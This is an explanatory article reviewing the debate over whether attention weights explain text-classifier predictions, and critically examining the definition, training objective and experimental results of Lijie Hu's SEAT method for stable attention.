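# Lijie Hu's work on stable and faithful attention explanations, including SEAT

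## The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output

Lijie Hu, an assistant professor of machine learning at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), works on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a model gave the output it did. Many language models use attention weights, numbers that set how much emphasis each word of an input gets. Hu and co-authors argue that these weights can explain an output faithfully only if they stay nearly the same under trivial changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or starting training from different random numbers. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a replacement for ordinary attention with this property, called Stable and Explainable Attention, and *Towards Stable and Explainable Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends it.

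The proposal responds to a dispute that began in 2019 among researchers in natural language processing. Many of them had been presenting attention weights as explanations of a model's output, and several papers that year tested whether this was justified.

### How attention works in a text classifier

The models in the dispute are small by today's standards. A typical one reads a film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. The steps below use the notation that Hu's team adopted from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019).

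1. The text splits into tokens, roughly its words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. An encoder reads the embeddings and produces one hidden state hₜ for each position t. In most of these experiments the encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions, so the hidden state at one word also carries information from its neighbours.
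3. A scoring function gives each hidden state a single number. A common version is eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q). Training sets v, W₁ and W₂, and Q is a query, for instance the encoded question in a question-answering task.
4. The softmax function converts scores to weights: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ). The weights are never negative and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
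5. The model adds up the hidden states in those proportions, h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · h_α).

People read attention weights as an explanation partly because there is exactly one per token, they require no extra computation, and a researcher can print them as a heatmap over the text, with the most heavily weighted words shaded darkest. The weights are also part of the computation that produces the prediction, not an explanation constructed afterwards. If the word "waste" has most of the weight in a bad review, a reader may infer that the model called the review negative because of that word.

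Step 2 is the weak point. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a hidden state may already contain information from other words by the time the attention weights are applied to it. A large weight at the position of "waste" therefore need not mean that the word "waste" was responsible for the output.

### The tests of 2019

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on sentiment, news, medical, question-answering and inference datasets.

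For the first check, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in a token's input, and leave-one-out, which is how far the output moves when a word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Between attention and gradients, the BiLSTM models averaged about 0.35 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST, single sentences from film reviews) and 0.44 on the longer IMDB reviews. On one synthetic question-answering task, the figure was −0.02. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.79, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the mixing in step 2. They did not treat gradients as the truth about importance, and they acknowledged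 that nobody knows how high the correlation should be.

In their second and best-known check, Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the tokens a hundred times and recorded the median change in output. In many cases the output barely moved, even where a single token had held most of the weight. They then searched for "adversarial" weights, as far as possible from the originals while the output stayed within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69, and the search often found weights close to that maximum distance. In one film review, the original heatmap highlights "waste" and the adversarial one highlights "was", but the model's prediction is the same for both, a 0.01 probability that the review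 is positive. In some cases changing the weights did change the output, as with hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, probably because a few specific words indicate the diagnosis.

In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) relay a plausible explanation for why attention weights matter so little. Mohankumar and colleagues found in 2020 that the hidden states of an ordinary LSTM tend to point in nearly the same direction, so their weighted average changes little when the weights change.

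Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by their effect on the final layer, leaving aside what the encoder had done to the words. They deleted the item with the highest weight, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the final layer again. In models that place attention over the sentences of a document, this changed the predicted class in 9.2% of test cases on Yahoo questions and 14.4% on IMDB reviews, compared with 1.8% and 3.6% when they deleted a random other sentence. The top weight is therefore some guide to which sentence affects the decision. Still, in more than 85% of cases, deleting the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged, although these models usually had ten sentences or fewer to attend to. Redundancy accounts for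 part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal its topic.

Serrano and Smith deleted items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the model's predicted class changed, and compared this with deleting them in order of gradient. If attention ranks importance well, no other order should need far fewer deletions. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but does not justify a decision.

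### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but challenged the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into a trained network, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. With 179 tokens in an average IMDB review and a single number as output, many combinations of weights could give nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation among several possible ones, so finding a second does not refute the first. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on this argument to treat attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation.

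They then ran four tests of their own, scoring models by F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

The simplest test set all the attention weights equal. On a news-topic task, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model had hardly needed attention, and shuffling its weights could not show whether attention explains its output. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

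Next they trained the same model from eight different seeds. A seed sets the random starting values for training, so differences between the runs show how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot on diabetes notes with a negative label, so Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable there.

In the third test, they froze the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM model and used them in a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. Arbitrary weights should not have helped this network, but it scored 0.753 on the diabetes dataset with the borrowed weights, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The order was the same on the other three datasets.

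Last, they built the kind of adversary they thought Jain and Wallace should have built. It was a complete second model, trained to match the first model's predictions on every text while making its attention weights differ from the first model's. On all four datasets they found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and F1 scores similar to the original's. But for a comparable change in the predictions, these weights could not differ as much from the originals as weights found separately for each text, and they mostly failed the third test. On IMDB the simple network scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights, against 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original ones. On the anaemia dataset, however, the adversary's weights did as well as any.

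In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention weights carry real information about which words matter. But they also confirmed, by a stricter method, that two models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, and they warned researchers who want attention to give the "one true, faithful interpretation". They concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

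Bastings and Filippova saw no compelling reason to prefer attention when the aim is to tell a developer which input words mattered most. Other methods, including gradients, are designed for that purpose and follow the whole path from word to output. This objection applies to any project that tries to repair attention as an explanation, including SEAT.

### Faithfulness, and where stability comes in

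Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two ideas that the dispute had confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but has little to do with how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

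Nobody can check an explanation directly against a model's "true reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers had relied instead on three assumptions, mostly unstated, which the pair wrote down without endorsing.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions is therefore unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary tests for this kind of unfaithfulness.

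Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights under this assumption.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heatmaps and deletion tests such as Serrano and Smith's make sense only if something like this is true.

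The prediction assumption links stability to faithfulness. An explanation is stable if it changes little under a new random seed or under a perturbation, which is a small change to the input, its embedding or the attention weights themselves. If a reviewer writes "movie" instead of "film" and the model's verdict stays the same, a faithful heatmap should stay much the same too. This is awkward to test on text because words are discrete, so researchers have to swap in synonyms or slightly alter the embeddings. A new seed produces a new model, so attention weights that shift from seed to seed while the predictions agree violate the model assumption instead.

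Instability under the right conditions counts against an explanation, but stability does not establish that the explanation is faithful. A heatmap that always highlighted the first word of the text would be perfectly stable but worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the prediction assumption was more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. They also expected every method to fail somewhere if the standard was perfection, and asked for a graded measure by which a method could be faithful enough for a given use.

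Hu and colleagues treat instability as the main reason why attention falls short of a faithful explanation, but the evidence in their paper's introduction is more suggestive than decisive. For instability across random seeds, they cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had varied the seed as a baseline and got a mixed result. For perturbations, they give a classifier with ordinary attention the sentence "This film is just plain horrible" and then "This movie is just plain terrible". The prediction goes from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive, while the attention weights move by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.012. This is a bad failure, but primarily of the model. Under the prediction assumption, explanations should be similar when the decisions are similar, and here the decision flipped.

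The example shows why the team wanted both the explanation and the prediction to be stable. The team also wanted to preserve what ordinary attention already offered, so SEAT must make nearly the same predictions as ordinary attention, give its highest weights to mostly the same tokens, and keep its prediction steady when the weights are disturbed. The second requirement assumes that ordinary attention's ranking of tokens is worth preserving, which Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, had given reasons to doubt. Hu's team set that doubt aside and asked the narrower question of whether attention can be made stable without losing its existing accuracy and explanatory value.

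## What SEAT requires and how it is trained

SEAT starts from a classifier that has already learned its attention weights w, which Hu and colleagues call vanilla attention. They look for replacement weights, w̃, for the tokens, while the rest of the model works as before. For a text x, the model predicts y(x, w) with the vanilla weights and y(x, w̃) with the replacements.

### The three conditions

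To compare the two sets of weights as explanations, the team counts how many of their top tokens they share. T_k(w) is the set of the k tokens with the largest weights, and the top-k overlap is

V_k(w̃, w) = |T_k(w̃) ∩ T_k(w)| / k.

If k is 7 and the two sets share six tokens, the overlap is 6/7, or about 0.86. The order of the tokens within the top seven doesn't affect the overlap.

Under Definition 2 of the paper, w̃ is a SEAT for w if it meets three conditions on every text x:

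1. **Closeness of prediction:** D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ. D₁ measures the difference between two predictions, so switching to the new weights may change the prediction by at most γ.
2. **Similarity of explainability:** V_k(w̃(x), w(x)) ≥ β. The new weights must keep at least a share β of vanilla attention's top k tokens.
3. **Stability:** D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ α for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R. Here δ is a list of changes to the weights, one per token, and R limits their overall size. No change within that limit may move the prediction by more than α, as measured by D₂.

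A good SEAT therefore has a small γ, a β close to 1, and a small α over a large R, but the definition does not specify exact values.

Hu and colleagues want the predictions to stay close because attention models perform well and a replacement should not reduce accuracy. They justify the overlap condition by arguing that the rank of a token's weight determines its importance, so a replacement that keeps the leading tokens also keeps the explanation. They choose k from prior knowledge of how many tokens matter. The overlap condition also separates SEAT from the work of Kitada and Iyatomi, who in 2021 trained attention to withstand deliberately harmful perturbations but did not tie the new weights to the old ones. Hu and colleagues object that, without this tie, nothing ensures that the new weights still explain anything.

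The stability condition is meant to protect against new random seeds, altered embeddings and swapped words. The team considers it difficult to model so many disturbances directly, but all of them change the attention weights, so the team treats them as noise added to the weights. They argue that if the prediction withstands any small noise of this kind, it is implicitly robust to whatever caused the noise.

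### A three-token example

To see how the conditions interact, suppose a review reads "Superb, quite funny". The model's score would be 2 with all the attention on "superb", 0 with all of it on "quite", and 1 with all of it on "funny". The actual score is the average of these numbers, weighted by attention, and a sigmoid function turns it into the probability that the review is positive.

| | superb | quite | funny | Score | Probability |
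|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution at full weight | 2 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Vanilla weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| Replacement weights | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.786 |

The predictions are identical, but vanilla attention gives the most weight to "superb", while the replacement gives the most to "funny". Their top-k overlap is therefore zero when k = 1.

This contradicts a remark in the published paper, where Hu and colleagues write that w̃ equals w if γ is 0. Here the weights differ even though the predictions are identical. Any weights on the line between (0.3, 0, 0.7) and (0.65, 0.35, 0) would also give a score of 1.3. Longer texts leave even more freedom, as with Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. The mistake does not undermine the definition and, if anything, shows why the overlap condition is necessary, since requiring only close predictions would allow a completely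 different heatmap.

Let R be 0.1, with the size of δ measured by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). A change δ moves the score by 2δ₁ + δ₃, which is at most 0.1 × √(2² + 0² + 1²), or 0.224. This holds for both sets of weights because the formula does not include the weights. In both cases the probability stays between 0.746 and 0.821, so the stability condition cannot distinguish between the two sets.

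The same is true of longer texts. In the paper's model, the score is a weighted sum, so the effect of δ depends on the hidden states and the final layer, not on the weights that δ disturbs. So if a replacement makes exactly the same prediction as vanilla attention on some text, vanilla attention meets the stability condition equally well on that text. New weights alone can improve stability only by changing the prediction. Any larger gain has to come from changes elsewhere in the network. Hu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their definition.

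### The training objective

To find a SEAT, the team turns the three conditions into a single quantity for training to minimise:

min over w̃ of 𝔼ₓ[ D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) + λ₂ L_Topk(w(x), w̃(x)) + λ₁ max_{‖δ‖≤R} D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ]

𝔼ₓ is the average over texts. Inside the brackets, the D₁ term keeps the prediction close to the vanilla one, L_Topk stands in for the top-k overlap, and the last term measures how far the worst permitted δ moves the prediction. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

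The training objective does not include the thresholds α, β and γ. An earlier form included α and β, but they are constants and do not affect which weights are best. Training therefore pushes the three quantities in the right direction without checking whether any text meets a chosen threshold, so a trained model is not guaranteed to satisfy Definition 2 for particular values of α, β and γ.

The team uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification, for both D₁ and D₂. It fits the definition imperfectly because it is zero only when the two predictions agree and are certain. For the two identical predictions of 0.786 in the example, it is 0.519.

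**Finding the worst perturbation.** Each round of training begins with an inner search for the δ that does the most damage to the current weights. Hu and colleagues take the method, projected gradient steps, from work on defending models against adversarial attacks:

1. Choose a starting δ.
2. Compute the gradient of D₂ with respect to δ, which shows how to change δ so that the prediction moves further, and take a small step that way.
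3. If δ is now larger than R allows, replace it with the nearest δ within the limit.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In the example, the δ that lowers the score most is about (−0.089, 0, −0.045). It reduces the vanilla weights to (0.511, 0.3, 0.055), which no longer sum to one. The definition permits this, but if δ had to preserve the sum, the largest possible shift in the score would fall from 0.224 to 0.141.

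The printed algorithm also averages the gradient over a batch of texts, so it produces one δ for the whole batch. The objective requires the worst δ for each text, and a shared δ is usually less damaging.

**Updating the weights.** An outer step holds δ fixed and changes w̃ to reduce the whole objective. The inner search then starts again, so the model is trained against perturbations aimed at its latest weights.

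**Replacing the overlap.** The outer step needs gradients, but the top-k overlap does not provide useful ones. The overlap is a count, so it stays constant while the weights change slightly, then jumps when two tokens swap places. In the example, moving the replacement weights from (0.3, 0, 0.7) to (0.49, 0, 0.51) brings "superb" much closer to the top, but the overlap stays at 0 and only becomes 1 after the tokens swap, such as at (0.51, 0, 0.49).

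Hu and colleagues first consider penalising the total difference between the two sets of weights, but that would ignore which tokens are at the top. Their substitute compares the weights only on the leading tokens:

L_Topk(w, w̃) = (1/2k) ( ‖w − w̃‖₁ over the top k of w + ‖w̃ − w‖₁ over the top k of w̃ )

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute differences. With k = 1, vanilla attention's top token is "superb", where the weights differ by 0.3, and the replacement's top token is "funny", where they differ by 0.6. The loss is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. When the replacement's weights reach (0.49, 0, 0.51), the loss has fallen to 0.26, so training can make progress before the overlap changes. The loss still jumps when the top token changes, but it has a usable gradient on either side of the jump.

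The substitute loss is stricter than the condition it replaces. Weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have the same top token as vanilla attention, so their overlap is perfect, but their loss is 0.3. The loss reaches zero only if the replacement weights match the leading vanilla weights in size as well as position.

The preprint's appendix gives k = 7, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1000. With these values, even small differences from vanilla attention's largest weights add a lot to the objective. If w and w̃ differ by a total of 0.01 over the top seven positions of each, the overlap term adds about 1.4. The D₁ term would add only 0.69 if a label's probability fell from 100% with vanilla attention to 50% with the replacement.

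Seven tokens is also a lot for a short text. Sentences in SST, one of the team's four datasets, average 19 tokens, and two random sets of seven from a sentence of that length would overlap by 37% on average. The paper's example, "This film is just plain horrible", has only six words. If each word is one token, all six are in the top seven whatever their weights, so the overlap condition has no effect, although the substitute loss still has one.

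kaustpradalab's *SEATv2*, the code repository for the 2025 paper, has users train a vanilla model first and save its attention weights, then train SEAT in a separate run of 20 passes through the data. The sample command keeps the three settings above and adds a perturbation radius of 0.001. If that radius is R, it is very small, about 2% of the average weight in a 19-token sentence. The separate run may matter more. If it also updates the encoder and the final layer, it can make predictions steadier in ways that new attention weights alone cannot.

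**A conflict in the signs.** Both the preprint and the published version print the outer step of Algorithm 1 as

w̃ₜ = w̃ₜ₋₁ − (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) Σ [ ∇D₁ − λ₁∇D₂ − λ₂∇L_Topk ],

where ηₜ is the step size and Bₜ the batch of texts. To reduce the objective, every term inside the brackets would need a plus sign. With the printed signs, each step would make the prediction less stable and drive the leading weights away from the vanilla ones. This is probably a misprint, since the preprint's appendix shows the substitute loss falling during training.

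### From stability to faithfulness

Hu and colleagues argue that noise in the data easily changes an unstable explanation, which prevents users from understanding the real basis of a prediction. They add that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can greatly change the explanation, making it unreliable for diagnosing a model. They conclude that stability is an important part of faithfulness and present SEAT as more faithful than vanilla attention because it is more stable.

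This is a reasonable argument against unstable explanations. It supports SEAT only if SEAT's explanations are stable and stable explanations of this kind reflect how the model reached its output, and Definition 2 guarantees neither condition.

The stability condition limits how far the prediction moves when the weights change, but a stable explanation requires the weights to stay much the same when the input changes. Suppose someone rewrites the review as "Superb, rather funny", and the three contributions remain 2, 0 and 1 but the weights go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0, 0.7). The prediction is unchanged and equally resistant to small δ, but the darkest word on the heatmap is now "funny" instead of "superb". If vanilla attention makes the same switch, both sets of weights can satisfy all three conditions. The published abstract describes SEAT as keeping both the attention and the prediction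 steady under perturbation, but the definition limits only the prediction.

Even for predictions, the stability condition covers less than the paper's argument needs. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the hidden states as well as the attention weights, and a new random seed changes the entire network. The condition keeps the hidden states fixed and considers only changes of at most R to the attention weights. So it protects the prediction from a synonym only if the attention weights change by at most R and the hidden states hardly change. Those may be fair assumptions for a particular model, but someone would have to test them.

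The overlap condition can work against stable explanations because it applies to every text. If β is 1, SEAT must have the same top tokens as vanilla attention both before and after a word changes, so whenever vanilla attention's top tokens change, SEAT's must change too. A lower β allows SEAT's top tokens to change less than vanilla attention's. If vanilla attention's top-k sets for two texts overlap by a fraction v, SEAT's sets for those texts can overlap by at most v + 2(1 − β). For example, with k = 7 and β = 6/7, SEAT may replace one of the seven tokens in each text. If vanilla attention keeps only four of its top seven after a synonym swap, SEAT can keep at most six.

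The same limit applies across random seeds if each new run has its own vanilla model as the reference. A team could avoid this by using one saved vanilla model as the reference for every run. But then the runs would agree partly because they all copied the same weights, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they reach their predictions in the same way.

Hu and colleagues also do not show that a stable explanation is faithful. They write that, ideally, R would be infinite and α zero. Taken literally, this means that no change to the weights could affect the prediction. Weights with no influence on a prediction cannot explain it, and Jain and Wallace had used this kind of insensitivity as evidence against attention as an explanation. In the paper's model, the ideal is possible only if every token contributes zero, in which case a yes-or-no classifier would always output a probability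 of 0.5. The definition does not set a minimum for how sensitive the prediction must be to the weights.

The overlap condition normally excludes a heatmap that is stable only because it never changes, since vanilla attention highlights different tokens in different texts. But this relies on vanilla attention's token ranking, which is disputed.

In the example, an overlap condition with k = 2 and β = 1 excludes the replacement weights, even though they describe their own model's final step better than the vanilla weights describe theirs. Vanilla attention's top two tokens are "superb" and "quite", so a SEAT would have to keep "quite" in its top two. But under the vanilla weights, "quite" adds 0.3 × 0 = 0 to the score, while "funny" adds 0.1. The replacement weights rank the words in the same order as their contributions to the score under those weights: 0.7 for "funny", 0.6 for "superb" and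 nothing for "quite".

There is still a good practical reason to stay close to vanilla attention. Researchers already use its heatmaps, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests suggest that its weights are not arbitrary. A replacement that kept the top tokens and made predictions steadier would be useful even if the original ranking was imperfect. Greater faithfulness is a stronger claim, and it would require evidence that SEAT's top tokens drive its predictions, for example from deleting those tokens and measuring how the predictions change.

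### SEAT++

In the abstract of the 2025 extension, Hu and six co-authors again describe SEAT as limiting changes to the prediction. They then introduce SEAT++, a definition based on SEAT that is meant to make the interpretation itself more stable under perturbation as well. The abstract does not give the new condition in symbols.

One natural way to achieve it would be to limit the difference between w̃(x) and w̃(x′) whenever x′ is a slightly altered version of x. The code suggests this approach. Besides the radius of 0.001, kaustpradalab's sample command sets a separate "x_pgd_radius" to 0.01. Since x is the paper's symbol for the input, this is probably the limit for a second search, for the most damaging change to the input or its embedding.

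Definition 2 allows the switch from "superb" to "funny" after a trivial rewording, but a condition of this kind would rule it out. If SEAT++ keeps the overlap condition, though, the two requirements will sometimes conflict. When a small edit sharply changes vanilla attention's top tokens, SEAT++ can either change with them and be unstable, or keep its own top tokens and lose some of the overlap.

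## What the experiments on text classifiers found

Hu and colleagues tested SEAT on four datasets of short texts, each with one of two labels. SST and Rotten Tomatoes contain text from film reviews, Hate contains tweets that may attack women or immigrants, and Emotion comes from a 2018 competition on feelings expressed in tweets. The training sets are small, ranging from 2,108 texts for Emotion to 9,000 for Hate.

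Each classifier uses a plain recurrent network (RNN), a BiLSTM, or BERT as its encoder. BERT is a language model that Google pre-trained and the team fine-tuned for each task. The experiments test a single attention layer on top of the encoder, not the attention layers inside BERT. A BERT hidden state already carries information from the whole text when it reaches this top layer, so Bastings and Filippova's objection about mixing applies in full.

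The team compared SEAT with vanilla attention and with five other training methods, which it re-implemented. All five disturb the model during training to make it more robust. Word-AT, from Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, makes the small change to the word embeddings that most harms the model's performance. Word-iAT, from Sato and colleagues, allows only changes that point from one word's embedding towards those of other words. Kitada and Iyatomi applied these two ideas to the attention weights, as Attention-AT and Attention-iAT, and added Attention-RP, which disturbs the weights at random.

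### Noise in the embeddings

In the main stability test, the team added random noise to the embedding of one token and ran the classifier again. It measured the change in the explanation by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the attention weights before and after:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m), with m = (α₁ + α₂)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the change in the prediction, the team used total variation distance (TVD):

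TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

Here i runs over the labels. With two labels, TVD is the change in the probability of either one. The team measured accuracy by F1 score on undisturbed test texts.

With BERT on SST and a noise radius of 0.001, the results were:

| Method | JSD | TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.005 | 2.605 | 0.912 |
| Word-AT | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.900 |
| Word-iAT | 0.241 | 0.054 | 0.895 |
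| Attention-RP | 0.086 | 0.127 | 0.893 |
| Attention-AT | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.907 |
| Attention-iAT | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.915 |
| SEAT | 2.77 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.036 | 0.907 |

Moving every weight up or down by 20% of its size gives a JSD of roughly 0.005. SEAT's JSD is equivalent to a movement of 0.15%. SEAT had the lowest JSD and TVD in all twelve combinations of encoder and dataset.

In this test, vanilla attention's weights changed less than those of each of the five rival methods in seven of the twelve combinations. The vanilla models' predictions appear much less stable, but the printed TVD figures that suggest this cannot be correct.

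Under the team's formula, TVD cannot exceed 1, because no probability can change by more than 1. Yet Hu and colleagues report a TVD between 15 and 24 for vanilla attention in the RNN and BiLSTM models at this noise radius, and values as high as 28.472 at larger radii. SEAT's reported TVD is also above 1 in four of the twelve combinations.

A different scale would not explain the figures either. The appendix shows how noise affects predictions for the sentence "This film is just plain horrible". With both Word-AT and SEAT, the probability of a negative label falls from 99.9% to 97.9%, so TVD should be 0.02 for each, but the printed values are 0.04 and 0.001. With vanilla attention, the prediction flips from 99.9% negative to 99.9% positive, which is a TVD of 0.998, but the printed value is 2.321. The vanilla model does fail on this sentence, but the printed distances can't be used to judge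 how much steadier SEAT's predictions are.

More noise should also increase TVD, but often it seems not to. As the radius rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the vanilla BiLSTM's TVD on Emotion barely changes, from 23.447 to 23.377. SEAT's TVD with the RNN on Rotten Tomatoes falls from 1.178 to 0.0003.

The JSD figures for embedding noise are more believable. JSD cannot be negative, and two of the figures are, but by less than a billionth. SEAT has a very large advantage at all four noise radii.

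### Synonyms

In the second test, run only on BERT, the team replaced one, two or three random words in each text with their closest synonyms. With one replacement on SST, vanilla attention's JSD was 0.315, almost half the maximum of about 0.69, while SEAT's was 1.55 × 10⁻⁶. This ought to be the most persuasive of the stability results, because readers can judge for themselves whether a synonym should change an explanation, whereas a noisy embedding usually corresponds to no actual word.

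All 48 JSD and TVD values for SEAT and the five rival methods with one replaced word are identical to their BERT results for embedding noise of radius 0.05. The same values appear again for two and three replaced words. Only vanilla attention's JSD and TVD change from test to test. SEAT's F1 also varies slightly, by at most 0.004.

Different disturbances would not produce 48 identical results to three or four digits, so these figures cannot describe all four tests. Until the team establishes which test the figures come from, they are not evidence that SEAT withstands synonyms. The figures for vanilla attention do suggest that synonyms disturb it badly, which supports the team's claim that attention is unstable but doesn't show that SEAT fixes the problem.

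### Random seeds

For the third test, the team trained RNN classifiers from several seeds and chose one as the base model. It then found the largest JSD between the base model's attention weights and those of the other models for a selection of test texts. The method resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's seed test. The team compared only vanilla attention and SEAT, and reported the results as plots without numbers.

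Hu and colleagues report that SEAT's divergences are smaller and less spread out on SST, Hate and Rotten Tomatoes, but they do not claim this for Emotion. They describe vanilla attention as unstable on SST and Hate, although the two panels they cite are labeled Hate and Rotten Tomatoes. If the SEAT runs shared a vanilla reference model, that would explain some of the agreement between them.

### Accuracy and overlap with vanilla attention

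At a noise radius of 0.001, SEAT's F1 is higher than vanilla attention's in seven of the twelve combinations, equal in one and lower in four, by at most 0.008. The team concludes that SEAT barely reduces accuracy. This is probably right, but the F1 scores are less precise than they look.

One reason is that Hu and colleagues used F1 on the test set to decide when to stop training. Researchers normally use separate validation texts for this and keep the test set for a final measurement. Because each method could stop at the point where it happened to do best on the test texts, all the F1 scores are probably a little too high, and not necessarily by the same amount.

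The F1 scores also vary for no apparent reason. Noise plays no part in F1, yet the vanilla RNN's score on SST ranges from 0.767 to 0.814 across the tables for different noise radii, a far larger spread than most of the gaps between SEAT and vanilla attention. None of the models does well on Hate. Their scores at the smallest radius range from 0.493 to 0.579, while guessing by coin toss would score about 0.50 or 0.54 on the test set's mix of labels, depending on the version of F1.

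The team uses F1 to check the first SEAT condition, closeness of prediction. F1 summarizes performance over a whole test set, but the condition applies to each text separately. Two classifiers that are each right 91% of the time could disagree on as many as 18% of texts. Comparing SEAT's predictions with vanilla attention's on each text would test the condition directly.

The experiments test the second condition more directly. After training, SEAT shared 93% of vanilla attention's top seven tokens on SST and Rotten Tomatoes. The overlap expected by chance is roughly 37% and 30%, respectively, for texts of average length in these datasets, so SEAT clearly preserves most of the original heatmap. Emotion would be a harder test, because its texts average 91 tokens and the chance overlap is only about 8%, but the team reports no overlap figure for it.

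### Whether the highlighted words drive the prediction

Stability tests compare an explanation with another version of itself, whereas deletion tests check it against the model's output. The team took two deletion measures from DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the model's confidence in label j for the full text x, and r is the set of tokens with the highest attention weights. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when those tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only those tokens remain, so lower is better.

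Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence drops to 40% without the highlighted words and is 93% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.02, which is strong evidence that the model relied on the highlighted words. A heatmap that never changed would usually fail this test. One weakness of deletion is that a sentence missing a third of its words may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

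The third measure, sensitivity, comes from Yin and colleagues. It is the size of the smallest change to the embeddings of the highlighted tokens that flips the prediction, combined over different numbers of highlighted tokens. The team treats lower values as better, reasoning that a small change to the words that matter should be enough to flip the prediction.

SEAT came first or tied for first on all three measures in every combination of encoder and dataset. With BERT on SST, its advantage over vanilla attention is striking:

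| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.003 | 0.310 | 0.009 |
| SEAT | 0.497 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

At face value, deleting vanilla attention's top words barely affected the vanilla model, while deleting SEAT's top words halved its model's confidence. The effect was much smaller on Rotten Tomatoes, where comprehensiveness was 0.040 for SEAT and 0.001 for vanilla attention.

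However, on SST the two methods highlight nearly the same words. If the 93% overlap holds for BERT, a better choice of words can hardly explain a rise from 0.003 to 0.497. The main difference must then be in the classifiers, with SEAT's depending much more on those words than the vanilla one does. SEAT's heatmap may be a more faithful account of SEAT's own model, but it would not be a better account of the vanilla model, which apparently relied little on those words.

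Sensitivity is also hard to compare across models, because a low value may mean either that the heatmap picked out the right words or that the model is easy to fool whichever words are perturbed. Serrano and Smith dealt with a similar problem by deleting random items as a control. Here, perturbing random words from the same text would help separate the quality of the heatmap from the fragility of the model.

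Some of these scores are also impossible if confidence is a probability. Comprehensiveness could then not exceed 1, but most of the RNN and BiLSTM values are above 1, and the highest is 6.558. The BERT values are all possible.

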